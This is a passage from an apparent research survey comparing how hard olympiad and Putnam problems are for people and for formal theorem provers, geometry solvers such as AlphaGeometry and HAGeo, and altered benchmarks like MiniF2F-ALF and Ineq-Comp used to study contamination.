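| Correlation with human rank | | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.52 |

For the correlations, unsolved problems count as the slowest and tied problems get the average of their ranks. All four correlations are positive, as AxiomProver's was, but none would be significant on its own.

Across the ten pairs of the five provers, the correlation between solving times ranges from 0.28 to 0.63 and averages 0.47. The average correlation between a prover's times and the human order is 0.38, so on this exam the human results predicted a prover's times nearly as well as another prover's times did.

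Much of the disagreement between provers may be noise, because each result comes from very few runs. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, for example, Aristotle missed A5 and B4. When *LEAP* gave Aristotle two runs per problem, it solved B4 but missed A5, B5 and B6. A5 was the only problem it missed in both comparisons.

Averaging the five provers' ranks removes some of this noise. The resulting order has a correlation of 0.42 with the human order, or 0.71 without B1, the problem that the most people solved. Choosing which problem to drop after seeing the results biases the correlation upward, so 0.71 isn't a fair estimate, but the increase does show that the mismatch comes largely from B1.

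The results of a weaker prover, Hilbert, matched human results less closely. In the tests for *LEAP*, Hilbert solved A2, A3, A4 and B6 but failed on A1 and B1, the two problems with the most human solvers. A4 and B6 had only 34 human solvers combined.

The systems ran under very different conditions, so their times in minutes are comparable only within a column. Numina-Lean-Agent ran everything in sequence, while Seed-Prover 1.5 could use up to 40 days of chip time per problem within a nine-hour window. The times for individual problems total 822 minutes for LEAP, 2,682 for AxiomProver and 3,889 for Numina-Lean-Agent. LEAP's results appeared six months after the exam, when solutions had long been public, so its run gives less protection against leaks than AxiomProver's.

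It is also unclear how independently Numina-Lean-Agent worked. Liu and colleagues allowed about $50 for most problems, $300 for B6 and $1,000 for A5. They write that the model had repeatedly become stuck on the main lemma of A5, so they adopted a method that gives the lemma to a separate agent. When Liu (2026) announced the result on the Lean forum, in *Numina-Lean-Agent solves 12 problems on Putnam2025*, Myers asked whether people had chosen these budgets and methods after watching earlier attempts. If so, he argued, the result would be closer to a collaboration than to an independent solution. Liu replied that the team had calculated the budgets only after the proofs were finished, and that the agent had split off the lemma on its own. This is hard to reconcile with the paper, which presents the method as the team's response to earlier failures. Either way, A5 was clearly the hardest problem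 for the system, since the system became stuck on it and received extra help.

### Four problems out of order

A4 had nine human solvers, the fewest on the exam, but it took AxiomProver less time than A1. It asks for the smallest k for which there are 2,025 real k-by-k matrices, arranged in a circle, such that two different matrices commute exactly when they are neighbours. Axiom reports that its mathematicians tried algebra and found separate constructions for up to ten matrices, but no general one. AxiomProver used projections instead. If v and w are unit vectors, the projections onto them are vvᵀ and wwᵀ, and their products are

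$$(vv^T)(ww^T) = (v\cdot w)\,vw^T, \qquad (ww^T)(vv^T) = (v\cdot w)\,wv^T$$

These are equal only if v and w are perpendicular or lie on the same line. It is therefore enough to find 2,025 different directions in three-dimensional space, arranged in a circle so that only neighbours are perpendicular. Most of the Lean proof checks that such a circle exists. Once a solver has this idea, the rest is fairly direct, which would explain why provers took a moderate amount of time on a problem that almost nobody solved in the exam.

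B1 is the opposite case. Every point of the plane is red or green, and whenever three points of one colour form a triangle, the centre of the circle through them has that colour too. Contestants had to prove that all points have the same colour, and 471 of the 507 did. AxiomProver found a geometric proof, though Axiom's team had thought it couldn't solve the problem without a geometry engine. Axiom's mathematicians couldn't follow the proof until they had drawn the figure. B1 was the slowest success for Seed-Prover 1.5 and the second slowest for LEAP.

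AxiomProver's delay on B1 was avoidable, however. Numina-Lean-Agent took 55 minutes, and its proof has 328 lines compared with AxiomProver's 1,179, by Liu and colleagues' count, which excludes comments and blank lines. A prover can take a long time on a problem because it happened to use an awkward argument, even if a shorter one exists.

A6 defines a sequence by b₀ = 0 and bₙ₊₁ = 2bₙ² + bₙ + 1, and the task is to find the exact power of 2 that divides certain differences between its terms. None of Axiom's mathematicians solved it, although one recognised the relevant theory. Only ten of the top 507 participants solved it, and 455 submitted nothing. AxiomProver succeeded with what the company calls brute force, including a clumsy way of differentiating power series that no person would choose. The company says this took five hours and the second-highest number of tokens, but its own published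 data give 259 minutes and the third-highest. By either account, a problem nearly impossible for people was of medium difficulty for the prover. Numina-Lean-Agent and LEAP each solved it in about 90 minutes.

For A5, human and machine difficulty differ less than Axiom suggests. The company lists it among the problems that were easy for people but laborious in Lean. The problem takes a sequence s of n − 1 plus and minus signs and counts the permutations of 1 to n that rise and fall in that pattern. Contestants had to find the patterns with the highest count, f(s). AxiomProver and the company's mathematicians used the same idea, cutting each permutation at its largest or smallest entry:

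$$2f(s)=\sum_{k=1}^{n}\binom{n-1}{k-1}\,\varepsilon(s,k)\,f(s_1,\dots,s_{k-2})\,f(s_{k+1},\dots,s_{n-1})$$

The left side counts every permutation twice, once for each kind of cut. On the right, ε is 1 if position k is a peak, a valley or an end, and can therefore hold the largest or smallest entry. Otherwise ε is 0. In an alternating pattern, ε is 1 at every position. The shorter patterns on either side of a cut are alternating too, so induction shows that no other pattern allows more permutations.

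The argument for A5 takes a few paragraphs on paper, but in Lean it was AxiomProver's longest and slowest proof on the exam. Contestants also found A5 hard, though its proof may look easy once explained. Only 24 of the top 507 participants solved it, and 314 submitted nothing. Relative to the rest of the exam, A5 was even harder for provers than for people.

The company's other examples of laborious problems are A2 and B2, both in calculus. A2 is to find the best constants a and b such that ax(π − x) ≤ sin x ≤ bx(π − x) for x between 0 and π. A graph makes the key inequality obvious, but a Lean proof has to establish it step by step. In B2, a positivity claim that a person would barely mention takes more than 60 lines. Although Lean clearly made these arguments longer than they would be on paper, the proofs were short compared with AxiomProver's others, at 556 and 417 lines, and B2 took less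 time than any problem except B3. Nearly 300 of the 507 participants solved each problem, so calculus isn't a strong example of a mismatch between human and machine difficulty.

### Combinatorics as the main exception

Both of the problems AlphaProof failed to solve at IMO 2024 were in combinatorics, as were the unsolved P6 at IMO 2025 and the problems that took longest to solve at IMO 2025 and Putnam 2025. Provers also struggled with combinatorics on larger problem sets. LEAP's drop between the Basic and Advanced olympiad problems was mostly in combinatorics, and Seed-Prover 1.5 solved only 48% of CombiBench, a combinatorics benchmark, compared with 88% of PutnamBench. *Seed-Prover 1.5* notes significant faults in CombiBench's formal statements, which make the 48% figure less reliable.

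Combinatorics can be hard for people too. P6 was in one of the IMO's hardest positions, and few people solved A5. The best evidence that the subject is harder for provers than for people comes from P5 of IMO 2024 and P1 of IMO 2025. Four of India's six contestants solved P5 completely, and P1 was in an easy position but took Seed-Prover 1.5 more than three times as long as P3.

Myers wondered whether Lean makes combinatorics hard for everyone or whether AI systems have a particular problem with it. In a reply in Zheng's thread, Zheng Yuan, one of Seed-Prover 1.5's developers, suggested that good combinatorics problems for training are hard to produce in Lean and easy to translate incorrectly, and that Mathlib's support for the subject had some gaps. Nobody has tested these explanations separately.

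B4 shows how an argument can become longer in Lean. The problem is to give an upper bound on the sum of the entries in a matrix of non-negative integers, where entries rise by at most one from each cell to the next. One of Axiom's mathematicians solved it with a picture that matches cells on a diagonal with cells containing a 1. AxiomProver instead worked through the properties of rows and columns, in 1,061 lines of Lean. Even so, the proof took only 112 minutes, about as long as A1.

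Not every combinatorics problem is difficult for provers. Putnam problem A3 is a game in which two players take turns changing one digit in a string of 0s, 1s and 2s, and nobody may repeat an earlier string. Axiom's team didn't expect a solution, but AxiomProver found one in 165 minutes, and LEAP and Numina-Lean-Agent each needed less than 45 minutes. The second player has a simple strategy that works whatever the first player does, so the proof doesn't have to examine every possible game. The subject label seems too broad to predict difficulty on its own. Provers may do better on combinatorics problems that depend on one short rule than on those with many overlapping cases.

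### Fitting machine effort to human solving time

A rank correlation shows whether problems come in the same order for people and provers, but not how quickly a prover's effort grows as problems get harder. If both human and machine effort are measured on a continuous scale, one can estimate this with a power law. Holmes and Schmitt did so for general-purpose AI models on 50 problems from Project Euler, where the answers are numbers and no formal proof is required. Their model is

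$$t_{\text{machine}} = a\,t_{\text{human}}^{\,b}$$

Human time again comes from the five fastest solvers, and machine effort is the number of tokens per correct answer, including tokens from failed attempts. Taking logarithms turns the curve into a straight line with slope b, which ordinary least squares can fit.

An exponent above 1 would mean that a model's effort grows faster than a person's as problems get harder. The mathematician Timothy Gowers had suggested something like this, arguing that people are better at ruling out unpromising lines of search. Holmes and Schmitt found an exponent below 1 for 20 of the 25 model configurations they fitted. For GPT-5.4, a was about 300 with human time in seconds, and b was 0.64, with a 90% interval from 0.49 to 0.80. The model would need about 18,000 tokens per correct answer on a problem that takes fast human solvers ten minutes. On one that takes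 them an hour, six times as long, it would need about 58,000, roughly three times as many.

This doesn't show that the models handle very hard problems better than people do, because each fit includes only problems that the model solved in at least half of its attempts, which excludes those it rarely solved. The cut-off matters somewhat. GPT-5.4's exponent is 0.75 with a cut-off of 25% and 0.51 with a cut-off of 75%. The models may also waste tokens on easy problems by checking their answers repeatedly, which would make the line flatter. The site measures human times from a problem's publication rather than from when someone starts work. Using only the fastest five solvers reduces this error but leaves out everyone slower.

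The exponent may well differ for formal provers. All five configurations with an exponent above 1 ran the model inside an agent that breaks problems down, tries again or uses tools, as AxiomProver and the other systems on the Putnam do. This is only weak evidence, because the intervals for most of those five were wide and several other agents had exponents below 1. Formal proofs also require a model to justify each step, while on Project Euler it can submit a number without doing so.

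A comparable study of provers would need several runs on each problem and human solving times, which neither the Putnam nor the IMO publishes. The number of human solvers is a poor substitute for solving time on the hardest problems. Nine people solved Putnam A4 and ten solved A6, but these counts don't show how long a strong mathematician would need for either problem without a time limit.

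## Geometry provers trained without human proofs

The provers that tackled the IMO and the Putnam in Lean start from language models trained on a great deal of human mathematics, which may be why they struggle with the problems people find hard. Geometry provers offer a way to check this, because some that solve olympiad problems were trained without human proofs, and a few were not trained at all. Their success rates still fall as problems get harder for people. It is less clear whether this comes from the problems themselves or from human choices built into the systems.

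### How AlphaGeometry works

*Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind prover for plane geometry. Its problems and proofs are written in a small language made for geometry, rather than in Lean, with statements such as "these three points lie on a line".

The training data starts with random diagrams. A program places some points and adds others by constructions from a fixed list, such as the centroid of a triangle or a point on a given line. A symbolic engine then deduces everything it can about the diagram. One part of the engine applies geometric rules of the form "if X, then Y". The other part handles angles, ratios and distances as linear equations. For example, the statement that angles ABC and XYZ are equal becomes

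$$s(AB) - s(BC) = s(XY) - s(YZ)$$

where s is the direction of a line, measured modulo a half turn. Gaussian elimination then finds new equalities that follow from the old ones. The two parts take turns until neither finds anything new.

Every fact the engine deduces is a theorem. The program traces each theorem back through the deductions to find a proof and the premises it needs. Some premises concern points that the theorem's statement doesn't require. For example, if the altitudes from B and C in triangle ABC meet at H, then AH is perpendicular to BC. The proof of this theorem uses two further points, D and E. The program moves such points from the statement into the proof as auxiliary constructions, the extra points that a solver has to think of adding.

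Trinh and colleagues generated 100 million different theorems from nearly a billion random sets of premises, and 9 million of the theorems have auxiliary constructions. The team trained a small language model only on these 100 million theorems. To solve a new problem, AlphaGeometry first runs the engine alone. If the engine finds no proof, the language model proposes a point and the engine runs again. This repeats for up to 16 rounds, and the search keeps up to 512 alternative sets of points at a time.

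AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 test problems from the IMOs of 2000 to 2022, and its symbolic deduction engine alone solved 14. None of the 30 appeared in the synthetic training data, so leaked solutions can't explain the results.

### Proof length and contestants' scores

Trinh and colleagues plotted the length of AlphaGeometry's proofs against IMO contestants' average scores on the same problems, on a scale of 0 to 7. The three solved problems with the lowest average scores, P6 of 2000, P3 of 2015 and P6 of 2019, had the three longest proofs, and all three needed the language model to add points to the diagram. But among problems with an average score above 3.5, the correlation was only −0.06. Scientific American's *AI Does Math as Well as Math Olympians* concluded that the machine seems to struggle with the same challenges as people, which fits the three hardest problems but not the easier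 ones.

The plot covers only solved problems, so it has at most 25 points. LMCRC's *imo_ag_30* explains that the test set splits two IMO problems into halves. AlphaGeometry solved both halves of one of them, so its 25 solved problems come from 24 IMO problems. If proof length were unrelated to human scores, the three lowest-scoring of 25 problems would have the three longest proofs about once in 2,300 cases. This figure somewhat overstates the evidence, since nobody had chosen the number three in advance, but chance is still an unlikely explanation.

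The lack of correlation among the easier problems is weaker evidence. At most 22 problems could remain, and even with all 22, the 95% interval around the correlation of −0.06 runs from about −0.47 to 0.37. The easier problems may also be too similar in difficulty to show a correlation. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (Duan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports human difficulty ratings for the same test set on a scale from 1 to 7, and 21 of the 30 problems are rated below 3.

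Comparing proof lengths also leaves out the problems AlphaGeometry failed to solve. According to *Newclid* (2024), which describes a rewritten version of the engine, these were P6 of 2008 (misprinted there as 2006), P6 of 2011, P2 of 2019, P3 of 2021 and the second half of P1 of 2008. AlphaGeometry therefore solved three of the six problems from positions 3 and 6, the hardest in the exam, and 22 of the 24 from other positions (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.04). The three it solved from positions 3 and 6 had its three longest proofs.

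However, Duan and colleagues found that one of the 25 proofs, for P1 of 2020, is wrong because it assumes without proof that three points lie on a line. If that problem counts as a failure, p rises to about 0.08. Lean's checker would reject a proof with such an error. When AlphaGeometry appeared, van Doorn (2024) wondered in a Lean forum thread titled *AlphaGeometry* whether the system's language was only semi-rigorous.

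### Solve rates without a language model

The engine alone shows the same pattern across exam positions. AlphaGeometry needed its language model to solve three of the six problems at positions 3 and 6 and failed on the other three, so the engine alone solved none of them. It solved 14 of the other 24 problems (p ≈ 0.02).

HAGeo, Duan and colleagues' solver, provides a larger test. It has a faster engine of the same kind but no language model. When the engine gets stuck, HAGeo uses coordinates to find points with some special property in the diagram, such as a midpoint that happens to lie on an existing circle, and picks one at random. It repeats this for six rounds before running the engine again. A simpler control adds random points without checking for special properties. HAGeo solved 28 of the 30 IMO problems, and the random control solved 24 (25 in the 2025 preprint of Duan and colleagues'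 paper).

Duan and colleagues also assembled HAGeo-409, a set of 409 olympiad geometry problems. Each problem's difficulty is its average rating, on a scale from 1 to 7, from users of ShuZhiMi, an olympiad mathematics program inside the Chinese app WeChat.

| Human rating | Problems | AlphaGeometry | Random points, 2,048 attempts | HAGeo, 2,048 attempts | HAGeo, 8,192 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
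| 1 to under 3 | 161 | 73% | 79% | 88% | 93% |
| 3 to under 4 | 112 | 39% | 55% | 78% | 83% |
| 4 to under 5 | 71 | 18% | 18% | 41% | 51% |
| 5 to under 6 | 43 | 5% | 5% | 12% | 16% |
| 6 to 7 | 22 | 0% | 0% | 5% | 9% |

With the five rating groups numbered 1 to 5, the correlation between difficulty and success is −0.52 for AlphaGeometry, −0.57 for random points and −0.59 for HAGeo with 2,048 attempts. All three are stronger than the −0.36 between MATH level and GPT-f's success on miniF2F, although the problems and labels are too different for a close comparison. The correlation doesn't depend on a language model, since it is at least as strong when the extra points are random.

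Adding random points also solved at least as many problems as AlphaGeometry in every group. AlphaGeometry ran here on one GPU with a much narrower search than in 2024, so this result doesn't show that its language model was useless. Duan and colleagues cite the falling solve rates as evidence that the ratings are reliable. This assumes that solvers and people find the same problems hard, but at least the ratings come from people and not from the solvers' results.

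### Wu's method solves different problems

HAGeo, its random control and AlphaGeometry all use the same kind of deduction engine, so they could share its blind spots. Wu's method, an algebraic procedure from the 1970s, needs neither geometric rules nor auxiliary points. It gives every point coordinates and turns the hypotheses into polynomial equations, rearranged so that each polynomial fᵢ introduces one new unknown. Repeated division of the conclusion, a polynomial g, by these polynomials gives

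$$I_1^{s_1}\cdots I_r^{s_r}\,g = q_1f_1+\cdots+q_rf_r+R$$

Here Iᵢ is the leading coefficient of fᵢ, the qᵢ are quotients and R is the remainder. If R is zero, then g is zero whenever the hypotheses hold and no Iᵢ is zero. The conditions on the Iᵢ exclude degenerate cases, such as a triangle whose corners lie on one line.

Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, ran Wu's method on a laptop and solved 15 of the 30 IMO problems, although their software couldn't express four of the others. Fourteen solutions took less than five seconds each, and the failed attempts ran out of memory as the polynomials grew. The fast solutions included P3 of 2021, a problem in one of the hardest positions that AlphaGeometry had failed to solve. The slowest solution took three minutes and was for P4 of 2015, which is in one of the easiest positions.

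Wu's method solved 15 of the 30 IMO problems and AlphaGeometry's engine solved 14. Together they solved 21, so 8 were solved by both. If their successes were independent, the expected overlap would be 15 × 14 / 30 = 7. The correlation is about 0.13, with a rough 95% interval from −0.24 to 0.47. There is therefore little sign that the same problems are hard for both solvers, neither of which uses learning, though 30 problems are too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

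Across broad difficulty levels, Wu's method does succeed less often on harder problems. In Trinh and colleagues' tests, an older implementation solved 75% of 231 mostly easier problems, including textbook exercises and regional olympiad problems, but only 33% of the IMO set. AlphaGeometry solved 98.7% and 83%, respectively.

### Structure or human choices

A problem that needs several auxiliary points should be hard for almost any solver that searches for them. Suppose each attempt adds six points chosen at random from 60 candidates, and the proof needs r particular ones. The chance that one attempt includes them all is

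$$\binom{6}{r}\Big/\binom{60}{r}$$

With 2,048 attempts, success is almost certain when a problem needs one or two auxiliary points, about 70% likely when it needs three, and 6% likely when it needs four. If people also find problems harder when they have to think of more points, this alone would produce a gradient like HAGeo's. It would also explain why AlphaGeometry's three longest proofs all needed points from the language model.

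But this explanation applies only to solvers that add points. Wu's method doesn't add any, and how hard a problem is for it depends on how large the polynomials become. The limited overlap between the problems it solves and those the engine solves counts against a problem having one underlying difficulty for every solver. HAGeo-409 would allow a much better test, but Duan and colleagues didn't run Wu's method on it.

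Human choices also affect which problems are hard for the engine. People wrote its rules to capture steps that geometers use, much as they wrote the tactics in miniF2F's `tidy` baseline. AlphaGeometry couldn't prove the second half of IMO 2008 P1, even though P1 is one of the easiest positions. Newclid's extended engine can prove it without any auxiliary points, so the failure reflected the limits of AlphaGeometry's engine more than the difficulty of the problem.

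AlphaGeometry 2, the successor that solved the geometry problem at IMO 2024, had similar gaps. Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025) report in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* that it solved 42 of the 44 IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024 that its language could express. Both failures were at position 6 and involve advanced techniques, such as inversion, that the engine lacks. Proving them with more basic steps would have required longer proofs and more auxiliary points. So a problem can require a long proof from a solver because its developers left out a technique that would shorten it. AlphaGeometry 2 also solved 20 of 30 especially hard problems that experts had shortlisted for the IMO but that never appeared there. This lower success rate again follows human difficulty, though the developers had also used the IMO problems to guide their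 design.

People still influenced the training data, though less strongly. The diagrams were random, but the list of constructions included centroids and other points that people had found interesting, and nearly 20 of the 231 easier problems appeared among the synthetic theorems. Even so, the resulting proofs can be unlike any human one, so a prover can agree with people about which problems are difficult without solving them in a similar way. For problem G7 of the 2009 IMO shortlist, Chervonyi and colleagues knew only of computational solutions. AlphaGeometry 2 proved it by adding 13 points, most of which a person would be unlikely to try.

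The choice of test problems could matter more. Contest committees prefer problems that a talented student can solve in an hour or two, and they leave out theorems whose only proofs are long and unstructured. AlphaGeometry's language also excludes about a quarter of IMO geometry problems, including inequalities and combinatorial geometry. Human and machine difficulty might agree less on the excluded problems. TongGeometry, another geometry system, generated 6.7 billion theorems, and its developers submitted ten to olympiads, which used three (*Proposing and solving olympiad geometry with guided tree search*). But people selected those three as well. A fairer test would be to have people rate or solve synthetic theorems drawn at random, then compare their results with a solver's.

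### How far the results apply to Lean provers

Like the `tidy` results on miniF2F, the geometry results show that a prover's success rate can fall as human-assigned difficulty rises even if the prover was not trained on human proofs. Training on human text could still make that decline steeper.

Chervonyi and colleagues took a Gemini model already trained on mathematical text, trained it further on synthetic geometry, and compared it with a model of the same size trained only on the synthetic data. The two did equally well on IMO geometry problems, so prior exposure to human mathematics made little difference to the total, though the models suggested somewhat different points. Chervonyi and colleagues don't break the comparison down by difficulty.

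Lean provers rarely attempt plane geometry, so it is hard to compare them directly with geometry provers on the same problems. According to *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, the AlphaProof paper, gaps in Mathlib made many plane geometry problems impractical even to state. Aristotle writes Lean for other subjects but uses a separate engine for geometry, with a model trained on synthetic data supplying auxiliary points, as described in Harmonic's *Introducing Yuclid+Newclid 3.0*.

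AlphaGeometry also divides the work differently from Lean provers. Its language model only has to suggest points, and its engine reliably carries out every deduction its rules allow. On the FATE algebra problems, Lean provers had trouble with Mathlib's theorems, a problem AlphaGeometry doesn't have. The Lean provers' success rates could well match human difficulty less closely than the geometry solvers' do.

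## Contamination: what happens when known problems are altered

The problems in miniF2F and most of those in PutnamBench were public years before current provers were trained on web data. Success rates may therefore partly reflect contamination, the presence of test problems or their solutions in a prover's training data. Contamination may also be more common at some difficulty levels than at others. New contests avoid it but provide only a few problems a year, so researchers also alter known problems and check whether provers can still solve them. On miniF2F, alterations lowered success rates by at most about five percentage points, and IMO problems remained the hardest. Altering inequality problems lowered success rates far more, though memorized solutions don't seem to be the main reason.

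### How leaks can bend a difficulty gradient

Famous olympiad problems have many published solutions, so leaks could help provers most with the hardest problems. Easy problems are less famous, but they resemble much more of the training data. Suppose a prover would solve a share q of the problems at some level without any leak, and can also recall a proof for a share c of them, whether or not it could have solved them anyway. Its observed success rate is then c + (1 − c)q, and the gap between easy problems (E) and hard ones (H) is

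$$(q_E-q_H)+c_E(1-q_E)-c_H(1-q_H)$$

A recalled proof changes the result only if the prover would otherwise have failed, and provers fail more often on hard problems. The next table uses assumed true success rates of 80% for easy problems and 30% for hard ones.

| Easy problems recalled | Hard problems recalled | Observed success, easy | Observed success, hard | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
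| 0% | 0% | 80% | 30% | 50 |
| 40% | 40% | 88% | 58% | 30 |
| 10% | 50% | 82% | 65% | 17 |
| 50% | 0% | 90% | 30% | 60 |

Leaks that are equally common at both levels make the gradient flatter. They would make it steeper in this example only if they were more than 3.5 times as common among the easy problems as among the hard ones.

Similar problems, rather than exact copies, could well be that unevenly distributed. When Leang and colleagues built the training data for Pythagoras-Prover, 83% of the first 239,824 proofs that Lean accepted came from a collection derived from MATH and a set of school word problems. More than half of miniF2F's test problems also come from MATH. The team removed training problems that matched a benchmark problem too closely in wording, formal structure or proof pattern, but many loosely similar problems could remain. The filter also covered only the team's own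 data, not the text used to train the Qwen3 language models that Pythagoras-Prover was built on.

### MiniF2F-ALF

In June 2026, Leang and colleagues released MiniF2F-ALF, an altered version of the miniF2F test set. They altered problems in five ways: simplifying a problem, generalising it, proposing a lemma for it, breaking its proof into steps, and reformulating it. They also changed numbers and renamed variables. A language model wrote five candidate variants of each of the 244 problems, and the team kept the two that scored as least similar in meaning to the original, for a total of 488 variants.

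All five provers tested did worse on the variants. With 32 attempts per problem, Goedel-Prover-V2-32B fell from 88.1% to 83.6%, Pythagoras-Prover-32B from 89.8% to 85.0%, and the 4-billion-parameter Pythagoras-Prover from 86.1% to 83.2%. However, the 88.1% comes from the Goedel team's paper. Leang and colleagues ran the Goedel provers themselves and counted the problems that one prover solved and another missed. Those counts imply the following results for four of the provers.

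| Prover | miniF2F | MiniF2F-ALF | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythagoras-Prover-4B | 210 of 244 (86.1%) | 406 of 488 (83.2%) | 2.9 |
| Pythagoras-Prover-32B | 219 of 244 (89.8%) | 415 of 488 (85.0%) | 4.7 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 203 of 244 (83.2%) | 403 of 488 (82.6%) | 0.6 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 212 of 244 (86.9%) | 408 of 488 (83.6%) | 3.3 |

These are small drops. Even the largest has a p-value of about 0.08 if the two sets are treated as independent samples.

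The Pythagoras provers should have had an advantage, because their training data included variants made with the same five kinds of alteration. Leang and colleagues see signs of this in the 4B Pythagoras model, which lost 2.9 points while Goedel-Prover-V2-32B lost 4.5. But measured against the team's own baseline runs, Goedel-Prover-V2-32B lost only 3.3 points and the smaller Goedel prover almost none, so the drops are little evidence that training on variants made the Pythagoras provers more robust.

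Many solutions could have leaked even if the success rate drops only slightly on altered problems. If Pythagoras-Prover-32B's true success rate were 85% and recall added the other 4.7 points, it would have memorized about 31% of the test set, since it could have solved most of those problems anyway. The drop is an estimate of how many successes depended on the original statement, here about 12 of 219. This estimate could be too low, because simplified variants may be easier than the originals and a memorized method may still work after the numbers change. It could be too high if other variants are harder.

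### Whether failures spread to easier problems

Leang and colleagues report that altering the problems spread the failures to categories that should be easy. AMC and IMO problems made up 66% of the problems that at least one of the four provers failed to solve on the original test set, and 55% on MiniF2F-ALF. MATH problems rose from a small share to 20%. But these are shares of the failures, and MATH supplies more than half of the benchmark. Dividing the failures in each category by the number of problems in it gives failure rates.

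| Category | Original: at least one prover failed | Variants: at least one prover failed |
|---|---|---|
| IMO | 13 of 20 (65%) | 22 of 40 (55%) |
| AMC | 14 of 45 (31%) | 27 of 90 (30%) |
| All others | 14 of 179 (8%) | 40 of 358 (11%) |
| – AIME | | 4 of 30 (13%) |
| – MATH | | 18 of 260 (7%) |
| – Custom exercises | | 18 of 68 (26%) |

Success rates still fall as human-assigned difficulty rises when the problems are altered. The share of variants that at least one prover failed to solve was about eight times as high for IMO problems as for MATH problems. AIME variants again look easier than AMC variants, but a difference that large would occur by chance about one time in ten. The real uncertainty is greater, because two variants of the same problem are likely to have the same outcome.

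The failure rate rose from 8% to 11% outside the AMC and IMO, but chance could easily explain an increase that small. If provers had relied on published solutions to famous olympiad problems, the rate should have risen most for the IMO, but it fell there. This is weak evidence against such reliance, because the provers solved few of the original IMO problems and the variants may include simplified versions of the ones they failed to solve.

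The clearest change is that all four provers failed on the same problem more often, rising from 9.0% of the original problems (22 of 244) to 13.9% of the variants (68 of 488). The share on which at least one failed hardly changed, from 16.8% to 18.2%. The two 32B models disagreed at about the same rate on both sets, on 3.7% of the originals (9 problems) and 3.5% of the variants (17 problems), although Leang and colleagues cite the higher count on the variants to argue that the altered benchmark separates strong provers better.

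Shared failures are what one would expect if some of the variants are false. The team checked that each variant was a well-formed Lean statement, but a well-formed statement can still be impossible to prove. Take the AMC problem in which ab = a − b implies a/b + b/a − ab = 2. If someone changes the hypothesis to ab = 2(a − b) and leaves the conclusion alone, Lean accepts the new statement as well-formed. Yet a = 1 and b = 2/3 satisfy the hypothesis and give 1.5, so no prover can prove it. (The correct conclusion would have ab/4 in place of ab.)

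The four provers together proved 420 of the 488 variants, so at least those are true. All four failed on the other 68, compared with the 44 expected at the original rate of 9.0%. About 24 false statements, or 5% of the benchmark, would therefore account for the whole increase. Variants that are true but harder, or weaknesses that the four provers share, could also raise the failure rate.

### Ineq-Comp: easy changes to inequalities

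The benchmark *Ineq-Comp* (Zhao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) controls its alterations more tightly. It starts from 75 introductory inequality problems, called seeds, each with a human-written Lean proof. A third of the seeds use the AM-GM inequality (the average of non-negative numbers is at least their geometric mean), a third use the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the rest use other techniques.

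Each seed has two variants. For example, one seed states that if x, y and z are positive and add up to 3, then xyz ≤ 1. Its Type I variant adds a second copy with new variables a, b and c, and asks for a proof that xyzabc ≤ 1. A person can prove the two inequalities separately and multiply them. Type II variants make a substitution, such as replacing every variable with its square, so the same argument still works. Every variant follows from a seed with a verified proof, so none should be false.

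The next table averages the success rates over the three groups of seeds.

| Prover | Attempts | Seeds | Type I | Type II |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 32 | 66% | 47% | 42% |
| | 3,200 | 80% | 67% | 63% |
| Kimina-Prover-Preview-Distill-7B | 32 | 50% | 19% | 36% |
| | 3,200 | 67% | 43% | 48% |
| Goedel-Prover-SFT | 32 | 43% | 9% | 20% |
| | 3,200 | 49% | 20% | 29% |

The success rates of all three provers fell far more here than any prover's did on MiniF2F-ALF. These three are older and smaller than most provers in that comparison, so the results may not hold for current systems.

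In one comparison, provers did better on the problems judged harder for humans. Zhao and colleagues generated 100 problems by combining pairs of seed problems, and collected 50 inequalities from contests, exams and training materials. The collected problems are generally more complex and often need several techniques, but provers solved them at least twice as often as the combined ones. The team judged how hard the problems are for humans but didn't measure it. Their judgment has partial support, because OpenAI's o3 reliably broke transformed problems into parts and solved them in ordinary language.

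Some loss on Type I variants is unavoidable, because a single attempt has to prove both halves. If each half succeeds with probability p, both succeed with probability p². This effect can't explain Goedel-Prover's results on the AM-GM problems. It solved about half of those seeds within 32 attempts, so its chance per attempt was probably above 2% for most of them. At 2%, both halves would succeed once in 2,500 attempts, and 3,200 attempts would yield a proof about 72% of the time. Goedel-Prover solved only one of the 25 Type I variants within 3,200 attempts.

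The proofs suggest a reason. Goedel-Prover often treated a doubled problem as one large inequality and called `nlinarith` with a list of squares as hints. Doubling the variables makes the algebra much larger for this tactic, while a person only has to repeat a short argument. Another model correctly split a problem into its two halves in its written reasoning, then gave the whole inequality to `nlinarith` anyway. During training, DeepSeek's prover learned to divide problems into subgoals, which may be why its success rate fell the least on Type I variants.

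### What a deliberate leak does

Zhao and colleagues also ran two experiments that separate knowing a solution from being able to adapt it. In the first, they gave general-purpose models the complete Lean proof of the seed along with the variant. A 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 solved an average of 26% of the variants without the seed proof and 50% with it, given 128 attempts each time. Zhao and colleagues emphasise that the models still struggled, but success nearly doubled, so missing knowledge of the seed's solution seems to explain some of the failures. It can't explain the half of the variants that the model still failed to solve when it had a correct proof of the seed to adapt. They did not give this test to the specialised provers.

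The second experiment amounts to deliberate contamination. The team created thousands of problems by altering and combining the 25 AM-GM seeds, had a language model prove them with the seed proofs as a guide, and trained Goedel-Prover on the results, mixed with some of its earlier training data. The other 50 seeds stayed out of the new problems. These are the success rates with 32 attempts:

| Problems | Before training | After training |
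|---|---|---|
| AM-GM seeds | 49% | 90% |
| AM-GM, Type I | 0.4% | 33% |
| AM-GM, Type II | 14% | 15% |
| Cauchy–Schwarz seeds | 35% | 30% |
| Other seeds | 47% | 38% |

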